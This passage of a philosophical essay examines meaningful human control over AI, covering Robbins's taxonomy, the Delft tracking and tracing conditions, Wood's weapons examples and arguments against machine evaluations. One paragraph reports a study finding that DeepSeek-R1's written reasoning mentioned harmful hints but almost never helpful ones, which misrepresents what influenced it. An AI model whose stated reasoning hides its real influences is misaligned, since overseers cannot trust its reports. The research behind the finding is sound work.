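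The Delft paper also uses the word "human" differently. In the tracking condition, the word refers to the people whose reasons count, not to how a machine reaches its outputs. A machine can meet the condition without any moral reasoning, as a car might on a road without cyclists.

The account also fits more than one row of Robbins's table. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss collision-avoidance software that steers an airliner away from another plane but can be overridden by the pilot. They hold that a pilot should check beforehand that the system will let her do what she ought to do. If she skips the check and later cannot prevent a collision, her responsibility traces back to that omission. But she also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so the responsibility may trace back to one of them instead. Designers have a duty not to make her check impossible or unduly difficult.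 The example therefore involves both designers and operators, and the Delft view that cars should follow the public authority's traffic rules adds governments.

The part of Robbins's charge that still holds mostly concerns the person subject to the decision. The Delft conditions would have been met if an official had fully understood the software that flagged Weizman and accepted responsibility for it, and if the software had responded to all the relevant moral reasons, including fairness to travellers. Weizman might then have been less likely to be flagged, but if he had been, he might still have received no explanation and no chance to appeal. The Delft account includes his interests only through the reasons that the system tracks, which gives him no control of his own. The account also does not address whether a society is losing control over its idea of a good life.

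These are real omissions from a general account of human control, but they matter less in one that is mainly about keeping someone responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also present their conditions as necessary, so others could add a condition for subjects.

### Choosing among the meanings

The thirteen entries describe different aspects of control. Effective control and a human-like style are rival standards for what control is. Designer, operator, subject and government specify who has control, while training data, inputs and outputs specify what is controlled. Control involves both, so a hospital does not have to choose between control by the operator and control over outputs. The classification works best when Robbins combines entries from different parts of it, as he does for the weapons debate.

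Several of the meanings also overlap. A government that bans AI from some setting is both a human in control and an example of limiting AI's use. Control over the things that matter is hard to distinguish from control over the good life. A person without the right training seldom has effective control, so effective control already covers much of what the training meaning requires.

The list can still serve as a set of questions to ask about a system. The greater difficulty is that there is no rule for deciding which meanings a given system has to satisfy. Requiring all thirteen would sometimes be absurd. An enemy tank crew, for example, would get a say in where a missile aimed at them lands, because they are its subjects. But if companies can choose, they may pick a meaning that they already satisfy. Robbins admits this gap and leaves it to future work to determine which meanings apply to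 which systems and to turn them into properties that engineers can build, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues did for the Delft conditions.

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic, writing at about the same time, comes closer to a rule. Davidovic objects that people who call for meaningful human control seldom say what it is for. She distinguishes five purposes and argues that the purpose should determine where in a system's life people exercise control and what they need to know:

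- **Safety and precision.** Evidence about what reduces errors should decide whether a person makes the final decision, oversees the system or only controls its deployment.
- **Responsibility and accountability.** There is more freedom about where to put the responsible person, and even an arbitrary assignment may do if it is clear. Accountability sometimes requires only software that shows why a decision came out as it did.
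- **Morality and dignity.** If being killed by a machine violates human dignity, a person has to be the last link before a death.
- **Democratic engagement and consent.** The people affected need to understand enough to challenge a result, for example a risk score used in a parole decision.
- **Institutional stability.** The appearance of control may be enough. A backup driver might make an automated car no safer but lead pedestrians to trust it more.

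Robbins would call control of the last kind illusory, and Davidovic leaves open whether it is ever a good reason to involve a human. The other purposes help in choosing among the thirteen meanings. If the visa officer is there to catch errors, he needs information that lets him spot them, and someone should measure how often he does. If the aim is to let travellers challenge decisions, Weizman needs to be given a reason and a way to appeal, however much the officer knows. But the purposes can conflict. A border agency may think secret criteria make its checks more accurate, and travellers cannot challenge criteria they never see. Davidovic doesn't rank the purposes, so somebody still has to decide which matters most.

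### Control before the machine acts

Robbins's table also has no entry for when a person must exercise control, which might be while a system is acting or only beforehand. Wood (2026) argues in *Ethics and Information Technology* that control beforehand can be enough, even for weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch.

One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that detects its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. They can also limit its range, or require several sensors to agree before it fires. Wood argues that if they understand the weapon well enough to take these precautions, it extends their will and is under meaningful human control. He calls the demand for direct human control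 over each attack a "ban in disguise", since it would also rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades.

Wood contrasts such "will-extending" systems with "will-offloading" ones, where people defer to what software recommends. An officer who approves every strike may have less control than one who carefully limits a weapon and then releases it. The visa officer seems to have been in a similar position to the officer who approves every strike. According to The Intercept, he told Weizman, "you need to help me figure it out".

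Wood cites Robbins's paper but says the debate is about the control itself, not which humans have it. He also rejects the tracking condition. Suppose a smart thermostat cools an office because its owner is wearing a thick sweater, although a colleague with a medical condition is about to visit. The thermostat does not respond to the moral reason for keeping the room warm, yet Wood thinks the owner still controls it and has merely been forgetful. Similarly, he says, someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land.

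Robbins's question "over what?" helps here because the shooter controls the firing of the gun but not its effects, and the people below care about the effects. Wood himself says that users must be competent and able to foresee, within reason, what their tools will do, which makes the shooter a doubtful example of *meaningful* control. The thermostat is a better objection because it shows that people ordinarily call something controlled even when it doesn't respond to a moral reason. Defenders of the Delft account could answer that they were asking for more than ordinary control.

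The question of which humans have control also remains. Suppose the anti-tank weapon is sent out at night and destroys a bulldozer with its driver inside. On Wood's view, the weapon was under meaningful human control if its users knew of the risk and took sensible precautions. That is plausible as a view of who is responsible, but it gives the driver no way to protect himself. Wood does mention that users could program the weapon not to strike anything that carries a listed marking. If civilians knew those markings and could put them on their vehicles, the driver would have a little of the control that Robbins wants for subjects. Robbins describes a similar idea for traffic, a device from Princeton researchers that pedestrians could wear so that driverless cars recognise them.

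## The argument that evaluative judgments belong to humans, 2020 to 2025

The 2023 paper lists outputs among the things people may want to control, but gives no firm answer about which outputs machines should produce. Robbins had already given one in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020), a conference abstract in which he argued that machines should describe things and people should evaluate them.

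### Descriptive, thick and thin

Robbins gives the example of software that classifies a photograph. It could produce descriptive outputs, such as that the picture contains a man and a black bag and that someone took it indoors. It could also label the man "bad", which is a thin evaluative term because it condemns him while telling us almost nothing about him. "Suspicious" and "dangerous" are thick evaluative terms, which both describe and evaluate. Calling the man suspicious might convey that he is alone, wearing a ski mask and biting his fingernails, and also that there is something bad about this.

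Robbins worries most about thick terms, such as "suspicious", because whoever applies one decides which facts justify the negative judgment. He imagines a white neighbourhood whose residents keep calling the police about "suspicious" people. Each person they report has to deal with the police and learns that the residents don't want people like him around. If the residents called only because he is black, they have wronged him and should answer for it. Opaque software might label him suspicious for the same reason without anyone knowing. Robbins would therefore have the software output "loitering" and "solitary", which a person can check, and leave that person to decide whether the man is suspicious.

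The claim has since changed in scope. The hypothesis at the end of Robbins's thesis covers only evaluative outputs with morally significant consequences, such as detaining a suspect, so it might allow software to rate wines. In a talk at a Berlin research centre, *What Machines Shouldn’t Do* (2023), Robbins derived the rule from the requirements that a machine's outputs should need no justifying explanation and that people should be able, in principle, to prove the machine works. The 2023 paper is more cautious, mentioning the ban as a suggestion and calling "at the very least" for outputs that people can verify. Robbins (2025), in *What machines shouldn’t do*, stated the ban without these qualifications and gave four arguments for it, about testing, moral agency, changes in our values, and justification.

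All four depend on being able to tell descriptions from evaluations, and Robbins's own example of a description, loitering, is weak. To loiter is to hang around without a good reason. A woman waiting for a friend outside a bank and a man planning to rob it may stand in the same spot for 20 minutes, and calling only the man a loiterer is already a judgment. Robbins could keep the distinction by using a plainer output, such as "this person has stood by the door for 20 minutes".

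The choice of what to report is harder to deal with. If the software alerts a guard to people who stand still but not to people who carry shopping, he may well read every alert as "suspicious", whatever words appear on the screen. Some philosophers also doubt that thick terms divide neatly into a description and a verdict. If they are right, the guard also needs the video, because no list of neutral labels can replace seeing the person. Removing evaluative words from the screen therefore does not ensure that the guard makes the evaluation himself.

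### Can anyone test an evaluation?

Robbins argues that people cannot say how effective a machine is if its outputs are evaluative. His example in the 2023 paper is a prisoner labelled "high-risk", a label that nobody can check.

But courts release many people, and researchers can follow them. Suppose software gives 1,000 released prisoners a 30% chance of reoffending within two years. If about 300 of them do, the scores were accurate for that group. This tests the scores, though incompletely, because the people who stayed in prison may be different and the police don't learn of every crime. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (December 2025), Robbins himself counts "will be clicked on" as a verifiable label for an advertisement. A forecast of reoffending seems verifiable in much the same way.

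No such test can show whether 30% is *high*. One court might detain people at 30% and another only at 60%, because they weigh the safety of victims against the freedom of prisoners differently. The objection therefore leaves Robbins with a narrower but better rule, under which software may report the 30% and people should decide what to do about it. This rule also protects less, because a court could detain everyone above a fixed percentage, and the software's forecast would then determine the outcome of each case, even though people chose the percentage.

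### Moral agency and who stands behind a verdict

Robbins also argues that machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. In the 2023 paper, he compares a machine that calls social interaction bad to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions, because neither has evaluated anything. On this reading, the danger is that people receive what looks like an evaluation when nobody has made one.

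Formosa and Ryan, replying to Robbins and van Wynsberghe's earlier paper among others, conclude that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* takes a similar view of general AI, which it expects to need moral judgment to behave well across its many uses. An agent that manages someone's correspondence, for instance, has to treat some messages as more important than others. The example shows that the ban would rule out a lot of useful work, though not that the agent has moral agency.

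Sparrow and colleagues (2025) raise a more direct problem in *The Testimony Gap*. They argue that if machines cannot be responsible for what they do, this also affects when their outputs can serve as reasons for *belief*. The lack of responsibility would then be a problem for outputs such as "this image contains a bag" as well as "suspicious". Robbins could answer that people can look for the bag themselves instead of trusting the software. That is a good answer, but it makes his argument depend on verification instead of agency.

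The 2023 paper contains another difficulty for the argument. It allows that a machine applying lending rules written by people might do better than a loan officer, since it never has a bad day. This machine has no more moral agency than one that learned its own rules from old loans, but people chose the first machine's rules and can defend them. Among machines that evaluate, Robbins therefore seems to object only to the opaque ones.

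### Software that changes what people value

Robbins worries that people may lose control over which facts count in someone's favour. If employers rely on software to find good candidates, applicants will learn what it selects for and change themselves to match. Software that learns from past hiring may also preserve an employer's old preferences after the employer has given them up. Robbins has pursued related concerns about recommender systems in the chapter *Recommending Ourselves to Death* (2023), and about generative AI and human expression in *Losing Our Voice?* (2025), written with Blundell.

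Values also change without AI, often in ways nobody planned. Academics have long used the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. It affects what hiring committees think a good researcher is, and a ban on evaluative outputs would not have prevented this, because the h-index is a count and contains no evaluative word.

Robbins mentions the h-index for another reason, to show that committees disagree about what to look for. He notes a growing movement to judge quality instead of quantity, such as by asking candidates for a writing sample. Academics could start that movement because they knew what the index measured and could say what it left out. A score whose basis nobody knew would have been much harder to criticise. So this argument, too, is strongest against opaque machines.

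### The good candidate

The last of the four arguments is that people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI cannot supply. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* develops this point by asking how people could check different kinds of output:

- **Third-party verification.** Someone can look at a picture to see whether it contains a cat, or take a biopsy to find out whether a mole is cancerous.
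- **Game scenarios.** A clear win or loss shows whether a move was good. When the Go program AlphaGo played a very strange move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, people doubted it until they saw how the game went.
- **Ideals.** These outputs pick out the best of something, such as a "good candidate" for a job, and Robbins thinks nobody can verify them.
- **Generative AI.** People can check the factual claims in a generated text, but the text itself is not correct or incorrect. It succeeds if it serves its purpose.

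Robbins argues that seeing how a person performs doesn't verify the judgment "good candidate", because a terrible candidate may happen to do well and the employer may have turned down someone better. This reasoning works for a single hire, but over several hundred hires luck would matter much less, and an employer could hire some of the people the software rejected and compare. The employer would still have to decide first what good performance is. A firm that measures sales will get a different answer from one that measures how much people help their colleagues, and a hiring committee exists partly to settle such questions.

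Since people cannot check the result directly, they might ask for an explanation. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, show how much each detail about an applicant contributed to a score. LIME makes small changes to the details, measures how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the score among the details. Suppose an average applicant gets 50 points. Experience alone would raise the score to 60, a degree from a famous university alone would raise it to 70, and both together would raise it to 90. Experience adds 10 points if we count it first and 20 if we count it second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 15. The degree adds 20 or 30 points, so it gets 25. The two credits add up to the 40 points that separate this applicant from the average one.

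A committee now knows that the degree counted for more than the experience, but not whether it *should* have. When a human member names a criterion, the others can ask why it matters. Robbins says a method that only identifies a criterion adds nothing to that conversation.

Robbins also doubts that the explanations are accurate. People use machine learning to find patterns that they cannot put into words, so nobody can check whether an explanation in words matches the pattern. Babic and Cohen (2023) make a related complaint in the *Minnesota Law Review*, calling these explanation methods "insincere-by-design" because they produce explanations after the fact. Robbins compares the methods to an outside committee that guesses why a hiring committee chose someone, without having spoken to the hiring committee.

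The comparison with translation goes too far. People can test an explanation by changing the applicant's university and seeing whether the score moves as the explanation predicts, but they can't easily show that nothing else affected the score. Software that never receives an applicant's race may still infer it from a name, an address or a combination of details nobody thought to check. An explanation can still reveal a bad reason, as in the thesis's watch-list example, so Robbins's conclusion that explainable AI has no ethical value doesn't follow.

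Evidence that these methods help people in practice is also weak. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a study in which fraud analysts saw a model's prediction either alone or with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a third method. None of the explanations improved their decisions. Robbins cites a 2024 study by Moreira Cunha and Diniz Junqueira Barbosa, in which people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning found SHAP's explanations confusing and did no better with them. Both studies measured how well people performed a task, not whether they noticed an unfair reason.

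Robbins sees little ethical need for explanations of outputs that can be verified, because a doctor learns more from a biopsy than she would from an explanation. That holds when software classifies a mole as cancerous, but if it classifies the mole as harmless, the doctor may never order a biopsy, and an explanation might be her only warning of a mistake.

When people need to know the reasons for a decision, Robbins recommends written rules instead of black-box models, for example that anyone who earns more than 5,000 euros a month gets a loan. But approving one applicant and rejecting another seems to imply that one is a better risk, so this remedy fits poorly with a ban on all evaluative outputs.

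### Human judges and language models

Human judgment is also opaque to some extent. Dorobantu and Wilks write in *Moral Orthoses* that machine-learning algorithms are ethically inscrutable, but that human behaviour is inscrutable in a similar way. A manager who says she chose an applicant for his experience may have chosen him for his accent, perhaps without knowing it.

People sometimes deceive themselves about their reasons. Robbins's best reply to this objection is that when a manager makes her own choice, her colleagues can question her, compare her reasons with her other decisions and hold her to them next time. Kozlovski's *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* takes an example from earlier work in which a manager called Herbert rejects an applicant on the advice of accredited software that he reasonably trusts. The software is biased against Black women. Herbert can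 explain why he followed its advice, but not why the software turned the applicant down, so he becomes little more than a messenger. This leaves him in a worse position than a manager who made her own choice, even if she might be deceiving herself about her reasons.

Language models complicate this reply because they can answer questions too. A model asked why experience matters for a job can give an argument, defend it and respond to a counterexample, none of which SHAP can do. A committee can assess the argument on its merits, as it would a colleague's. Robbins's complaint that an explanation only points to a criterion doesn't apply to such an argument.

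It still matters whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer, since a good argument for one applicant could hide a bias against another. Researchers test this by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that when Cornish and Rogers tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so a reader of its reasoning would have got a misleading picture of what had influenced it.

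The result concerns one model and one kind of puzzle. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other researchers' findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. A model can probably rate a CV without writing anything down, so those findings may not apply to hiring. For now, a committee can use a model's arguments as suggestions but shouldn't treat them as a record of why the model preferred a candidate.

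### When the reasons run out

Even perfect access to a machine's reasons would leave a problem that Kozlovski, a philosopher at Delft, calls reasons underdetermination. Sometimes the reasons neither make one option better nor make the two equally good. Kozlovski borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. But the person might remain just as torn, which suggests that the careers were never equal.

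This is a problem for the Delft tracking condition, because a system might recognise every relevant reason and still have no basis for selecting one output. Kozlovski gives the example of an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages, who could reasonably negotiate or punish. Engineers could assign a number to each reason and calculate an answer, but the numbers would be more precise than the reasons are. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of near and far reasons has the same weakness if it requires such numbers. Veluwenkamp's restriction to normative reasons doesn't help, because normative reasons are often the ones that fail to settle the matter.

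Tracing also becomes harder. If software recommends giving an organ to patient A because of her age, the doctor knows one reason in A's favour but not why it outweighed the different reasons in favour of patient B, so she cannot properly answer for the choice. Kozlovski thinks such an explanation may be enough to rule out clearly bad reasons, but not to justify choosing A over B.

The Delft account might survive if it required only that a system exclude the options that the reasons rule out and leave any remaining choice to a person. Kozlovski mentions a proposal by Goodman that AI should make no recommendation when such a choice remains, but warns that this could make systems much less useful if these cases are common. The system would also have to recognise them, which may be difficult.

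This gives Robbins some support. Hiring committees can disagree reasonably about whether research or teaching matters more, and software couldn't find the right weights however transparent it was. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Kozlovski discusses, holds that people in this position can commit themselves to an option and thereby create new reasons for it. Someone who commits to music, for example, makes it part of who she is. If Chang is right, software that chose for her would take away something valuable, which is a reason to leave such choices to people even when the software is fully transparent.

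But the same cases weaken the argument that people judge evaluations by their considerations. When the reasons don't settle a choice, neither a human committee nor software can show that its choice was better than the alternative. We also don't always want personal commitment to decide. The clarinettist is shaping her own life, but a doctor choosing between two patients is deciding about theirs, and a lottery might be fairer to them than the doctor's commitment to either.
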